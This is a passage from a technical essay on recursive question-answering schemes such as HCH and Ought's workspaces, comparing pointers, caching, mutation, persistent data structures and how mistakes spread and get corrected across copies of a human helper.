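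If the length of a pointer counts towards the length of a message, the pointer construction still works for machines that take exponentially many steps, because their addresses have polynomial length, but not for machines that take much longer. It then solves only problems in EXP, which weak HCH can already solve with plain text. Weak HCH with plain text can't go beyond EXP either, at least if every chain of questions ends. There are only exponentially many questions short enough for H to read, so a computer could answer all of them in exponential time by storing each answer.

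On this stricter accounting, what pointers contribute is also mostly a matter of cost, and a small example shows how large the difference is.

### Ten steps of a machine

Hubinger's posts contain no call counts, but it is easy to derive them from the corrected recursion. Let A(i) be the number of calls it takes to find the state and head symbol after i steps, including the initial call. Let B(i) be the largest number it can take to find a symbol elsewhere on the tape. Without caching,

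A(i) = 1 + A(i − 1) + 2B(i − 1)

B(i) = 1 + A(i − 1) + B(i − 1)

and A(0) = B(0) = 1. The values of A are 1, 4, 11, 28, 69, 168, 407, 984, 2,377, 5,740 and, after ten steps, 13,859.

A machine whose head stays over the same cell throughout needs all 13,859 calls, because no chain of questions about a neighbouring cell ends early. The machine that crosses off 1s takes ten steps on an input with nine 1s. It needs only 7,214 calls, because its head keeps moving right and so a question about the cell to the left needs only one subquestion.

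Most of these calls repeat each other. A question about a symbol concerns one of the times from 0 to 9, and at time i it can be about a cell at most 10 − i places from the head, on either side. This allows 110 different questions about symbols, and there are 11 more about the state, so a cache leaves at most 121 calls. No single run can need all of them, because the head cannot move in both directions at once. The maximum for one run is 76, which the crossing-off machine reaches on nine 1s.

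The table shows how many questions each method takes, not counting the original one.

| Method | What a question contains | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tape as text | The state and every symbol | 10 | 20 |
| Step numbers, no cache | The state or one symbol at a numbered step | Up to 13,859 | Up to 93,222,357 |
| Step numbers with a cache | The same | Up to 76 | Up to 251 |
| Tape behind pointers | The state, one symbol and two pointers | 10 | 20 |

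Without a cache, each extra step multiplies the total number of questions by about 2.4. With a cache, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps could take 502,501 questions, while the pointer tape would take 1,000. This is because a copy who receives pointers can work from the current tape, whereas a copy who receives a step number has to reconstruct the tape from its history.

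With a budget of 10,000 calls, a tree might not finish ten steps of the machine by one method but could run it for nearly 10,000 steps by another. Both methods "access" EXP, but they are hardly equivalent for a user with a limited budget.

### Objections to results about optimal models

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that no trained model can reach the optimum, because the schemes would then solve problems outside P, which physical computers can't do in practice. If the safety arguments for these schemes concern only the optimal model, they don't establish that any model people train is safe.

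Another commenter replied that P stands for the problems H can solve and was never meant literally. The first premise then means that nobody can build a machine to solve problems H cannot, which is much less plausible. The commenter added that P describes human ability poorly, because complexity classes describe how work grows with problem size, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time. People can solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P, such as logic puzzles with fewer than ten clauses, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

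Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum don't automatically apply to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad for the schemes, since it only means they need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. Others defended the proofs as a sanity check, comparable to preferring a learning algorithm that provably converges under ideal conditions, even though nobody will meet those conditions.

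A further comment in the thread seems to me more damaging than the original objection, because it concerns the choice of strategy.

In the HCH proofs, H simulates a Turing machine, and nobody expects a useful tree to work that way. The proofs have the same limitation as the lambda calculus test of Affable, because H starts with a complete procedure and only has to carry it out. By contrast, in the corresponding proof for debate, a scheme in which two models argue before a human judge, the debaters narrow down a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also how a real debate should work.

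Later work on debate addressed the problem of optimal models. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras observe that the original scheme relied on an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They look for protocols in which the honest debater has a manageable amount of work to do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes another change to the model, treating human judgement as an oracle, a black box that any computation can query in a single step.

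The oracle matters because some proofs about a weak checker interacting with a powerful prover require rewriting the checker's procedure as algebra. Nobody can do that to a human judge, and the results can fail when a random oracle replaces her. A proof relativises if it still works when everyone has access to the same oracle, and results about human judges should relativise.

Hubinger's constructions seem to handle machines that need a human judgement at some step, provided the relevant text is short enough for one H to read. A copy who has the whole tape can read the text and query the oracle. With step numbers, she first has to collect the text one symbol at a time, and with pointers she has to open it. If the judgement concerns an entire novel, the constructions don't help, because somebody still has to find a way to divide it up.

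### Passing state in and out of each call

If mutation doesn't make any new problems solvable, a pure tree must be able to imitate it. The usual method is to include the shared state in every question and answer. Suppose the copies multiplying 351 by 5019 want to share a notebook. The top H sends each copy a pointer to the current notebook, and each copy returns her answer with a pointer to a new version.

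| Question | Notebook handed in | Answer | Notebook handed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 300 * 5019? | #1, which is empty | 1505700 | #2, which adds "100 * 5019 = 501900" |
| What is 50 * 5019? | #2 | 250950 | #3, which adds "50 * 5019 = 250950" |

The copy with the tens now has an easier job, because she can take half of 501900. Nobody has changed an existing notebook, and anyone who wants to check her answer can open #2 and see exactly what she saw.

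The drawback is that she can't start until the copy with the hundreds has finished. If all 10,101 people in Ought's thought experiment had to read and update the same notebook, they would have to take turns, and the work would take about 2,500 hours instead of 45 minutes.

The top H could instead give #1 to both copies and let them work at the same time. Neither would benefit from the other's notes, and the top H would receive two new notebooks to merge. Merging is easy if the copies only added separate lines, but if they changed the same line in different ways, somebody has to choose between the changes.

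Lazy evaluation helps a little. The top H can give the second copy a pointer to the notebook that the first will return, so the second can start on whatever doesn't depend on that notebook. But once she opens the pointer, she has to wait for the notebook, even if the first copy wrote nothing useful in it.

None of this lets two copies see each other's notes while both are still working, as they could on a shared page. To imitate that, a coordinator would have to pause each copy after every action and give the latest notebook to whichever copy acts next. This is possible because Ought's contexts already divide work into single actions, but it forces the copies to act one at a time. Real mutation removes that restriction, but the result may then depend on which copy writes first.

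### How much work mutation can save

A pure program can avoid copying a whole notebook for each change by storing the pages in a tree. If a notebook has a million pages and each index page has pointers to 100 others, three levels of index are enough to reach every page. To change one page, H writes a new version of it and of the three index pages above it. The new notebook shares everything else with the old one. H therefore writes four pages per edit instead of one, and the old notebook remains intact.

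Pippenger uses this method, with a balanced tree, to show that for any impure Lisp program that takes T steps, there is a pure one that does the same job in at most a constant times T log T steps. If T is a million, log T is about 20 in base 2.

It is harder to show that a pure program ever has to be slower. Pippenger warns against relying on intuition here and gives the example of a queue, where items join at one end and leave at the other. The obvious program adds an item by changing the last link in place, but a construction by Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg needs no mutation and still takes a constant number of steps per item.

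His own example has s records, each with room for one symbol. Two chains of pointers run through the same records in different orders. In every round, the program reads s new symbols and stores them in the order of chain A, then prints them in the order of chain B. With mutation this is easy, because the program can write a symbol into each record as it walks along A, then print the symbols as it walks along B.

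A pure program can't put a symbol into an existing record. It has to create new records, but the old chain B still leads to the old ones, so the program has to work out again in each round which symbol goes where. Pippenger proves that this takes a number of steps proportional to s log s for most orders of chain B. The order in which the program prints the symbols depends only on the outcomes of its yes/no tests, and t tests have at most 2ᵗ combinations of outcomes. Since there are s! possible orders (s × (s − 1) × … × 1), the program needs enough tests to tell nearly all of them apart. For 1,000 records, that is about 8,500 tests per round, whereas the impure program does a fixed amount of work per symbol.

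The proof requires the computation to be on-line, meaning the program must produce each output before it receives the next input. Otherwise the program could read many rounds of symbols before printing anything and spread the work of finding the order over all those rounds. The proof also requires that the symbols come from an unlimited supply and that the program can only store them and test whether two are equal. Pippenger suspects that mutation saves work without these conditions too, but he considers a proof far beyond current methods.

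An ordinary HCH question arrives all at once, so the proof doesn't apply to it. A long conversation with a user comes closer to the on-line case, because the system has to reply before it sees the next message.

Even on-line, Pippenger's result depends on his pure programs being eager, meaning that they compute a value before storing it. *More Haste, Less Speed*, by Bird, Jones and de Moor, shows that a lazy program can solve his problem in linear time without mutation. Such a program can, for instance, give each record a reference to all the symbols it will receive and arrange the records in the order of chain B once, at the start. When a new symbol arrives, the reference already leads to it.

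Patchwork's pointers to future answers work similarly, so a lazy tree of this kind may avoid the logarithmic penalty, at least on this problem. Bird and his co-authors don't claim that laziness can replace mutation on every problem, and they concede that it makes a program's running time very hard to estimate.

### Keeping old versions cheaply

A system can also change data in place while keeping enough information to recover every earlier version. *Making Data Structures Persistent* (Driscoll, Sarnak and colleagues, 1989) describes general ways to do this for linked data structures.

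Their simpler method, called fat nodes, never erases a value. Each change adds an entry with a version number to the item. If someone corrects the shared number 5019 to 5091 in version 7, the item then contains "5019 from version 0" and "5091 from version 7". A copy of H working with version 5 will still find 5019, so a calculation can't mix the two numbers as long as everyone in it uses the same version. Storage grows by a constant amount per change, but finding the right entry takes time that grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

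Node copying removes this delay by giving every item room for a fixed number of entries. When an item is full, the system makes a new copy with only the latest values and redirects the items that point to it. Those items may also be full, so one change can set off a chain of copying. But the average time and storage per change stay constant over a long series of changes. *Partially Persistent Data Structures of Bounded Degree with Constant Update Time* (Brodal, 1994) improves this to constant time for every update.

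Node copying requires a fixed limit on how many items can point to any one item. A shared page that 10,000 workspaces refer to would break it, because replacing the page would mean redirecting all of them. The most widely referenced pages are often the ones most worth sharing. Fat nodes can handle such pages, but with the logarithmic delay. The open problems Driscoll and colleagues list include finding a faster method and combining two old versions into a new one, which a parent needs to do when siblings return separately edited notebooks.

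The paper claims that pure Lisp can simulate impure Lisp in linear time if no item has more than a fixed number of pointers to it. This claim is hard to reconcile with Pippenger's later theorem. His records satisfy the condition, since each chain points to a record only once, but he proves that the pure program must be slower.

The likely explanation is that writing each entry only once is different from never changing an item after creating it. Node copying can avoid overwriting entries, but it still fills in blank ones after it has created an item. A pure Lisp program has to fill in both halves of a pair when it creates the pair, so its pointers can lead only to things that already exist. Pippenger's proof relies on this property. A blank entry that a program fills in once, after creating the item, is closer to a pointer to a future answer than to an ordinary immutable object.

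H doesn't need to know which of these methods the system uses. Wuille and Schrijvers, in *Breaking the Complexity Barrier of Pure Functional Programs with Impure Data Structures*, propose transforming slow pure data structures into faster impure ones without exposing the programmer to the change. A question-answering system could similarly overwrite a page once nobody holds a pointer to the old version, and H would see no difference.

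### The effort of rewriting the tree

Counting steps leaves out the work of designing a procedure, which can exceed the work of running it when people write the instructions. In *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages*, Felleisen asks how much of a program has to change if a feature is removed from the language. He observes that comparing what languages can compute is useless, because nearly all of them can compute the same functions.

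Some language features are just abbreviations. A programmer who loses "repeat … until" can rewrite each such loop as a "while" loop and leave the rest of the program alone. In Felleisen's terms, a feature makes a language more expressive if removing it requires "a global reorganization of the entire program". He cites Steele and Sussman, who had already noticed that replacing assignment, the command that changes a stored value, tends to require rewriting large parts of a program.

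The same happens in a question tree. Suppose Ought wants to know how often the 10,101 people in its thought experiment look something up on Wikipedia. With a shared page, anyone who does so adds a mark, and nobody else has to do anything. In a pure tree, every answer has to include a count, and the 101 people who ask subquestions have to add up the counts they receive. Nobody has to wait, because the counts can be added in any order, but everyone's instructions have to change, even though most people never look anything up.

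Felleisen also finds that a more expressive language has fewer simple rules about which programs are equivalent. In a pure tree, asking "What is 300 * 5019?" twice and adding the answers gives the same result as asking once and doubling the answer. If answering also leaves a mark on a shared page, asking twice leaves two marks instead of one. A cache that skips the second call would then leave the page with only one mark, even though it returns the correct answer.

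## Workspaces that can be edited and that persist

Correcting immutable data creates a new object, and copies of H who hold the old one keep using it. Alternatively, H can be allowed to edit data in place, and Ought describes a series of designs that allow progressively more of this. The tree stays purely functional when H overwrites private notes, but not when H can change an answer that someone else has already used.

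### Adding, overwriting and rewriting

One workspace in Ought's write-up contains the question "How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?", which is also available as pointer #1. H has asked for the volume of a dime and received 0.34 cubic centimetres. She has also asked for ways to approach the task and received #2, a list of five approaches. Next, she has each approach applied to the task, which produces #3, a list of five results.

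In an append-only workspace, #3 appears below the earlier lines, which stay where they are. The workspace therefore grows with every step, but H still has only 15 minutes to read it and act. Ought wants the visible part to have a fixed maximum size, so some of a long workspace will eventually be hidden.

Registers avoid the growth. A register is a named slot that holds one action and its result, and H chooses which slot the next result goes into. If she picks A, the new result replaces the volume of the dime stored there.

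| Register | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | The volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres | The results of the five approaches, #3 |
| B | The five approaches, #2 | The five approaches, #2 |

The next H can no longer see the volume. If one of the five results is ten times smaller than the others, she has to ask for the volume again to tell whether someone mistakenly used 3.4 to produce it.

A workspace can also be free text, in which H may change any sentence. This is probably the most natural format for people, but the system needs a rule for where to put an answer if the text around the question has changed since H asked it. Edits to free text are also harder to automate than operations on registers. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, which sets out the organisation's best guess for a practical system, favours free text anyway, on the grounds that the system should first work well for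 people. The software could name every paragraph, list item and link so that H can refer to them in messages to other workspaces.

Ought itself points out a problem with overwriting. A series of people who each take one action was supposed to stand in for one person thinking for longer. That person would remember the volume of the dime after deleting it, but an H who sees only the latest version never knew it. Ought suggests that this may not matter if the system stops trying to approximate the person thinking for longer and simply gives H 15 minutes to make one change to the workspace in front of her. This makes her job clearer, but the volume is still lost. Saving the old versions would preserve it, though H would have to use some of her 15 minutes to read them.

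### Workspaces that stay open

Ought wanted to go further because recursive question answering is demanding for H. She can delegate some of the work, but she still has to divide the task well and say how far others can rely on her result. Editing helps because she only has to make a small change, but it ends as soon as somebody submits an answer.

A persistent workspace stays open after it contains an answer. The system can show it to one H after another, and each either makes a small improvement or leaves it unchanged. The first answer can be useless. In Ought's example, the answer to "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" starts as "I don't know" and improves as people add notes and subquestions.

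Two rules keep the tree consistent. If H changes an answer, the system passes the new answer to the parent workspace and marks that workspace as stale, meaning another H needs to look at it. If H edits a subquestion, the system passes the new text to the child workspace and marks that workspace as stale. A workspace therefore keeps its identity when its question changes.

### Correcting a leaf after the root has answered

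The multiplication 351 * 5019 illustrates these rules. As before, the top workspace has subquestions for the hundreds, the tens and the sum. Suppose the copy working on the hundreds also asks "What is 3 * 5019?" and the copy working on the tens asks "What is 5 * 5019?". There are then six workspaces on three levels.

The H who multiplied 3 by 5019 swapped two digits and returned 15075 instead of 15057, so the hundreds came to 1507500 and the top workspace's answer was 1763469. The system showed the leaf to another H only after that answer was given, and this H noticed the mistake.

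| Call | Workspace | What H finds | What H changes | What becomes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 * 5019 | The answer 15075 | The answer, to 15057 | The hundreds |
| 2 | 300 * 5019 | 15057 from below, but the answer 1507500 | The answer, to 1505700 | The top |
| 3 | 351 * 5019 | 1505700 from below, but 1507500 in the question about the sum | The question about the sum | The sum |
| 4 | The sum | A new question with the answer 1763469 | The answer, to 1761669 | The top |
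| 5 | 351 * 5019 | 1761669 from below, but the answer 1763469 | The answer, to 1761669 | Nothing |

The correction takes five calls, and nobody has to look at the tens or the leaf below them. Building the whole tree from scratch would take 11 calls if each H either asks one question or replies.

The top workspace needs two visits because somebody typed the number 1507500 into the question about the sum. If the question had contained a pointer to the answer instead, the system could have marked the sum as stale as soon as the hundreds changed, which would have saved the third call. The change would have gone directly from one sibling to another without their parent seeing it.

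Changing a sub-answer also doesn't always change the answers above it. If the top question had asked for the product to the nearest hundred thousand, both the old and the new sum would round to 1.8 million, so the last H would not need to change its answer.

Until the fifth call, however, the top workspace shows a wrong answer. After the fourth call, its body contains the right sum, but the answer underneath is still wrong. Anyone who has already taken the first answer away is worse off, because the system marks workspaces as stale but cannot notify people who have stopped looking at them.

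### Who works next, and with whose budget

In Ought's account of the plain tree, exactly one workspace is waiting for an action at any point. In a persistent tree, any workspace might benefit from another look. H sees only one of them, so an algorithm has to choose. The stale marks are a natural guide because their role is roughly that of "waiting for an action" in the plain tree.

Ought thinks that cycling repeatedly through all the workspaces may be enough if answers only need to become good eventually, but this can take many calls. In the example, a system that ignores the marks and goes through the six workspaces level by level from the top needs 15 calls to get from the correction of the leaf to the right answer at the top, and H has nothing to do in ten of them. In a tree of 10,101 workspaces, each round takes 10,101 calls.

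The order of corrections affects the number of calls even when the system follows the marks. Suppose both leaves contain mistakes. Carrying one correction all the way to the top before starting on the other takes ten calls. Correcting both leaves, then the hundreds and the tens, before returning to the top takes seven, because one H can replace both numbers in the question about the sum.

An earlier design left this choice to the people and programs doing the work. *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (Stuhlmüller, 2017) describes an outline of notes that human helpers and a machine-learning system edit together while they talk with a user. At each step, the system either changes the outline or chooses the action WAIT, which pauses it until somebody else changes something. Everyone can see the notes, so each contributor has some basis for deciding whether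 to act, whereas an H in a large question tree has no comparable view of the tree. Mosaic also let users edit question trees without distributing the work between them. Ought's progress update of July 2018 suggests that a human manager could hand out the tasks in a first experiment.

Budgets are harder to adapt to persistent workspaces. In the plain tree, a subcall eventually stops and returns its unused budget, but a persistent workspace never stops. Ought's best guess is that a parent should give each child a small budget and increase it later if that seems worthwhile. An increase would mark the child as stale so that someone can use the extra budget, and workspaces could return what they don't need. Ought says in *Networks of Workspaces* that it has little confidence in this scheme.

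One difficulty is that a parent in the plain tree decides how many calls a subcall may use, whereas a change to a persistent leaf creates work for everyone above it. Suppose the multiplication started with a budget of 20 calls. Building the tree took 11 and correcting one leaf took five, which leaves four. Correcting the other leaf would also take five, so the system would run out after the fourth and the answer at the top would still be wrong.

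The changes may also never end. If one worker prefers "1761669" and another prefers "1,761,669", they can keep changing the answer back and forth, and each change makes the parent stale. A budget would stop them, but it might also stop a useful correction in another branch.

### Christiano's case for never changing anything

Beyond these practical difficulties, Christiano has a more fundamental objection to mutation, which concerns what H is supposed to do. In his meta-execution scheme, copies of H decide on each action without seeing the whole input. He gives the objection when explaining why meta-execution never changes a message or an agent.

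He concedes that many models of computation look equally suitable at first sight. But his aim is to build a stronger agent out of copies of a weaker one while preserving the weaker one's values. The copies contribute those values by trying to be accurate and helpful, and everyone already has some idea of what that means in a conversation. If H can only answer questions, that idea is all she needs, and she doesn't have to know what anyone will do with her answer.

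If H can write to shared memory, she has to decide when a change is right, which depends on how other people use the data. Programmers settle this with "contracts", which are each program's expectations about who may change which data and what the data will mean afterwards. The copies of H have to start with whatever expectations are built into them, so they would need one contract that suits every object in every computation. Christiano knew of no such contract as simple as giving a helpful answer, though he invited readers to suggest one.

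Suppose a shared page gives the length of an American football field as 109.1, in metres. One copy of H has a parent who wants yards, so she changes the number to 119.3. Another copy, calculating the area, multiplies that number by the width in metres and gets a result 9% too large. Neither was careless from her own point of view. In a purely functional tree, the first copy would have told her parent "119.3 yards" without changing the number everyone else was using.

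Ought's instruction to return whatever is most helpful to the caller has the same gap. It requires H to provide yards, but it doesn't cover the stranger who needs metres, even though H can now affect that stranger without going through her parent.

I think the argument is stronger against a shared page than against a persistent workspace. Even in a purely functional tree, H often doesn't know who will read her answer, because a cache may reuse it or her parent may pass on a pointer to it. This does little harm, since anyone can check which question the answer belongs to. A persistent workspace also has a question at the top, so it is still fairly clear that H should improve the answer to that question. The page with the number 109.1 has no question, so two people could reasonably disagree about what belonged there.

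The protection fails if two parents share a workspace and one of them edits the question. Suppose both ask "What is the size of a football field?" and the system saves effort by sending them to the same workspace. If one parent changes "football" to "soccer", the other will get the size of a soccer field. To prevent this, the system would have to give the editing parent a separate copy before the edit, or never share workspaces.

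### Norms, typed fields and owners

People manage to write to shared documents, so it must be possible to supply the missing contract. The football page gives some idea of how much work that takes.

A written norm might require H to leave existing numbers alone and put any conversion on a new line. This would have prevented the mistake, but it would also prevent H from correcting a number that is wrong. If the norm makes an exception for wrong numbers, H has to recognise them, and somebody who knows that the field is 91.4 metres long without its end zones might well "correct" 109.1. Each further exception takes up some of H's 15 minutes, and whoever writes the norms has to foresee how people will use the page. Norms therefore don't refute Christiano's claim, which was only that no contract is as simple as being helpful.

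Typed fields let the software enforce part of the contract. A field called "length in metres, including end zones" would have no place for an answer in yards, and readers could see from its name why the number isn't 91.4, the length without end zones. But the designer has to know in advance which fields people will need, which is easier for a question about the length of a football field than for one about how to invest $100,000.

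The links between entries can have types too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use such links to manage the long-term memory of a language-model agent. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded. It flags a claim supported by that address for verification, and marks a decision that used the claim as of historical interest only. It keeps the original text of all three, so it can still answer questions about where the user used to live.

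This makes clear what a change should do to everything that depends on it, but somebody has to record the dependencies. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, human annotators recorded them. Even with correct dependencies, it was uncertain whether spreading changes through them improved final answers. When the researchers stopped changes from spreading, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not a statistically significant difference.

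A question tree already records who asked whom and which pointers they passed on, but it misses anything that H copies by hand, such as the 1507500 in the question about the sum. PACMI's marks are cruder than having H revisit a workspace, because they depend only on the type of link. The decision loses its status even if it would have been the same in San Francisco, whereas H can look at a stale workspace and leave the answer as it is.

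The remaining option is to give each page an owner, who alone may change it. Anyone else can request a change by asking a question such as "Should the length be 119.3?", and the owner can reply that the page uses metres. Writing to shared memory becomes a matter of answering questions again, so the helpfulness standard applies, although the owner has to be helpful to every reader, not just the person asking.

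Some evidence suggests that checking before writing is worthwhile. *STALE* (2026) tested language-model assistants on 400 situations in which new information implicitly invalidates an old memory. Even when assistants recognised that a memory was out of date, they often failed to act on the new information, and they did especially badly when one change should have invalidated other memories. Adding a step that decides what to do with existing memories when writing improved the results substantially. However, the test concerns an assistant's memory of a user, whereas an owner in a question tree would also have to settle conflicts between writers with different purposes.

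Having an owner causes delay, because everyone who wants a change has to wait their turn. Splitting the page among many owners shortens the wait, but then somebody has to keep the parts consistent. The owner is also a different H each time, so she knows how people use the page only if earlier owners wrote it down. If H is a model that takes little compute to run, the extra calls may be acceptable, but anyone whose next step depends on the owner's reply still has to wait.

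### Designs that allow some change

Ought keeps data functional but says there are clean ways to allow mutation when interacting with the outside world. One is the single-use resource pointer to a user.

The user changes with every message, but no copy of H can observe this as a mutation, because nobody still holds a pointer to the user's earlier state. From H's side, each exchange therefore behaves like a function. The order of events is also clear, since each pointer comes from the previous exchange. But if H sends the user a foolish message, she can't go back to &1 and try again. And since nobody can copy the pointer, this scheme is a poor way to share a page that many copies of H want to read.

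The other method is to run the whole tree again with a longer transcript after each reply, which keeps every run purely functional. But if the tree has 10,101 workspaces, a conversation with ten replies from the system takes at least 101,010 calls without caching. Human workers might also choose a different plan on each run, making the system's fifth message contradict its fourth. Passing a note about the current plan from one run to the next, as Ought suggests for state in general, would make this less likely.

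Most of the tree may not depend on the latest message. Ought therefore proposes combining the two ideas by treating a new message like any other edit, marking the workspaces that depend on it as stale, and leaving the rest alone. This resembles self-adjusting computation, a technique for updating a program's result when its data changes. As *The Marriage of Incremental and Approximate Computing* (2016) explains, the system divides a program into steps and records which steps depend on which. After a change, it repeats the steps that used the changed data, then the steps that depend on those, and reuses stored results for everything else.

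Self-adjusting computation overwrites old results as it goes, which a purely functional design forbids. Yet Acar, Blume and Donham (2011), in *A Consistent Semantics of Self-Adjusting Computation*, proved that an updated program ends up with the same value as a purely functional run on the new data. Each time a program reads data, their system records where the data was, what it was and which part of the program used it. The proof requires that pointers form no cycles and that every pointer leads to something that exists. They failed to prove the result on paper and succeeded only with the help of a proof checker.

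A persistent workspace doesn't have this guarantee, because H revises an old answer instead of working out a new one. She may leave a mediocre answer alone although she would have written a better one from scratch. To get the guarantee, the system would have to restore each workspace to its state before the changed answer arrived, insert the new answer and let H continue from there.

In the multiplication, somebody at the top would then have to ask for the tens again, because her number for the hundreds would be different. A cache could supply the answer, but the correction would take six calls instead of five. H would also have to always respond the same way to the same input. A perfectly consistent H would never have corrected the leaf, so the system has to treat that correction as new data from outside.

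*Incremental Query Processing on Big Data Streams* (2015) objects that recording all the dependencies takes time and storage, and doubts that the technique works well across many machines, where a change on one can trigger work on another. This objection is serious if each step takes a microsecond, but much less so if each step takes a person 15 minutes.

The shape of the tree matters more. *Efficient Parallel Self-Adjusting Computation* (2021) bounds the work an update takes by how much of the computation changes, and notes that short chains of dependent steps suit both updates and parallel work. When copies summarise a novel, a correction to the last summary may have to travel through all 400 copies in the chain, whereas it reaches only three in the three-level arrangement.

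A store can also allow additions but no edits. In an append-only log, a correction is a new line that refers to an old one, so the earlier text remains. The log still grows, so a copy of H who reads it later sees more lines. The tree remains purely functional only if each question specifies how much of the log to read, for example "up to line 12". A copy who reads only that far will miss any correction added after it.

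Versioned stores work the same way for data that people want to edit freely. Programmers use them to let several AI coding agents work on one project. In the set-up ezyang (2026) describes, the project is a stack of saved changes, each building on the one before, and every agent has its own working copy. If somebody amends an early change, the system creates new versions of it and of the changes that build on it. The other agents stay on the old versions until the "follow" command moves them to the new ones. ezyang considers it an advantage that this doesn't happen automatically.

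This arrangement answers part of Christiano's objection. A writer has to know how everyone uses the data only if her change reaches them without their consent. Here the readers decide when to accept the change, and they know what they are using the data for. Each computation also stays pure, because it uses a single version throughout. But the readers have to take time to decide, and a reader who never accepts the change keeps working with the mistake.

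### What Ought chose, and what it built

In *Networks of Workspaces*, Ought chose a system with recursion, pointers, caching, edits and persistence, mainly because answering questions recursively without persistence had proved "challenging" in its experience. Ought left out agents who take follow-up messages, partly because they serve much the same purpose as edits and partly because updating dependent work through a dialogue would be inconvenient. To talk to a user, the system would re-run the computation with a new transcript and track what depended on it.

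Patchwork has neither edits nor persistent workspaces of this kind, even though Ought built it as the foundation for the next version of Mosaic. In its documentation, Ought lists edits under future work, to reconsider if asking a question again with the old computation attached doesn't imitate them well. Edits might also help when the system guesses an answer in advance and later has to replace it.

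The imitation is weakest at correcting mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as the swapped digits. The person at the top can ask for 351 * 5019 again and attach the old computation, and the new copies can reuse the tens. But she will do this only if she suspects that 1763469 is wrong. The mistake is in a leaf two levels below her, and in Patchwork nobody returns to a finished leaf unless a new question requires it.

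## How a mistake spreads and how it is corrected

A copy of H has to read a mistake before it can correct it, and any copy that reads the mistake without noticing it may pass it on. Which copies read it depends on how they share their results.

Suppose a parent needs the length of an American football field with its end zones. The right figure in Ought's example is 109.1 metres, but the copy of H who handles the question gives 91.4, the length without the end zones. In a plain tree, the parent uses 91.4 to calculate an area and returns 4,460 square metres to her own parent, who uses the area to estimate the cost of the turf. The mistake reaches only the ancestors of the copy who made it, but it gets harder to recognise on the way up, because the parent sees a length that she could look up, while the copy two levels above her sees only a price.

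With a cache, the system reuses 91.4 for every caller who asks the same question, so the mistake reaches all of those callers and their ancestors. Without the cache, two branches might have computed 91.4 and 109.1, and a common ancestor could have noticed the conflict, but now both branches use 91.4. A caller who doubts the answer and asks again in the same words gets 91.4 a second time, which looks like confirmation.

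On a shared page, every later reader sees the number, wherever she is in the tree. One reader may write the area underneath, and another may use that area to work out the cost of the turf. If someone then corrects 91.4 to 109.1, the other two lines are still wrong, and a copy of H who reads only the cost can't tell that it depended on the length.

### A small model of exposure and repair

How much these differences matter depends on how often readers notice mistakes. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. Each reader who sees the mistake has a 0.05 probability of catching and correcting it, independently of the others.

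The tree has four levels below the root, and every workspace above the bottom level has three subcalls, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 workspaces. Each parent asks her three questions at the same time, so she can't include the answer to one in another. A mistake in a bottom workspace can then affect only its four ancestors out of the 120 other workspaces. It gets past the root uncorrected with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

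Now suppose the same 121 copies share a page, and 90 of them read it after someone has written the mistake there. The mistake survives all of them with probability 0.95⁹⁰, or about 0.01. The expected number who see it is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁸⁹ = (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 20

because each reader sees the mistake only if everyone before her missed it. About 19 of those 20 miss it, and they may already have used the number by the time somebody corrects it. The page almost certainly ends up right, but far more copies have worked from a wrong number than in the tree.

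| Chance that a reader catches the mistake | Tree: gets past the root | Shared page: survives 90 readers | Shared page: expected readers who see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | Practically 0 | 5 |

In the tree, the mistake reaches few copies when parents ask all their questions at once. If they ask one at a time, and the mistaken copy answers before anyone else in the tree, her number could reach all 120 others. But it can enter a new branch only if someone writes it into a question, so an ancestor who catches it protects everyone above her and every branch that hasn't started.

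A cache does worse than the plain tree on one measure, the chance that a given mistake gets past the root. Suppose the same question comes up once under each of the root's three subcalls, so that one stored mistake has ten ancestors. Each path carries it to the root with probability 0.95³, so at least one path does so with probability 0.997. If the root has a single chance of 0.05 to notice, the mistake gets past her with probability 0.95. But H answers the question once instead of three times, so he has fewer opportunities to make the mistake. The expected number of callers with a wrong answer is the same either way, but with a cache either all three get a wrong answer or none do.

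So far, readers have only corrected the page. Suppose a reader who sees the right number changes it to a wrong one with probability 0.01, perhaps because she knows the length without the end zones. After many readers, the chance that the page is wrong settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%, whatever the page said at first. Here 0.05 is the chance that a reader corrects a wrong number. Adding more readers then no longer helps, even though the page is still unreliable. By comparison, a right answer that passes through four ancestors has only about a 4% chance of ending up wrong.

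Persistent workspaces let many copies of H read an answer without exposing much work to a mistake in it. If the system shows an answer to 14 copies before anyone uses it, there is a better than even chance that one catches a mistake, and none of their other work depends on the answer. But doing this for all 121 workspaces takes 1,694 extra calls. Ought suspected that this kind of repeated improvement was related to reliability, and asked whether anyone could make the relation more precise. Reliability matters because more calls mean more chances to fail. If H gets 1% of steps wrong, a tree of 121 steps contains at least one mistake about 70% of the time.

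### When every reader has the same blind spot

In the model, each reader has an independent chance of finding the mistake. But copies of the same H have the same knowledge and habits, so if one misses it, the next may well miss it too.

For example, the product 351 * 5019 must be a multiple of 9, because 351 is 9 * 39. The digits of any multiple of 9 add up to a multiple of 9, which gives people a quick way to check the answer. The wrong answer 1763469 also passes this check, with digits that add up to 36, because swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of 9. If every copy of H checks products this way, 90 readers are no more likely to find the mistake than one. A reader who divides by 11 instead will find it, since the correct product leaves a remainder of 8 and 1763469 leaves 4.

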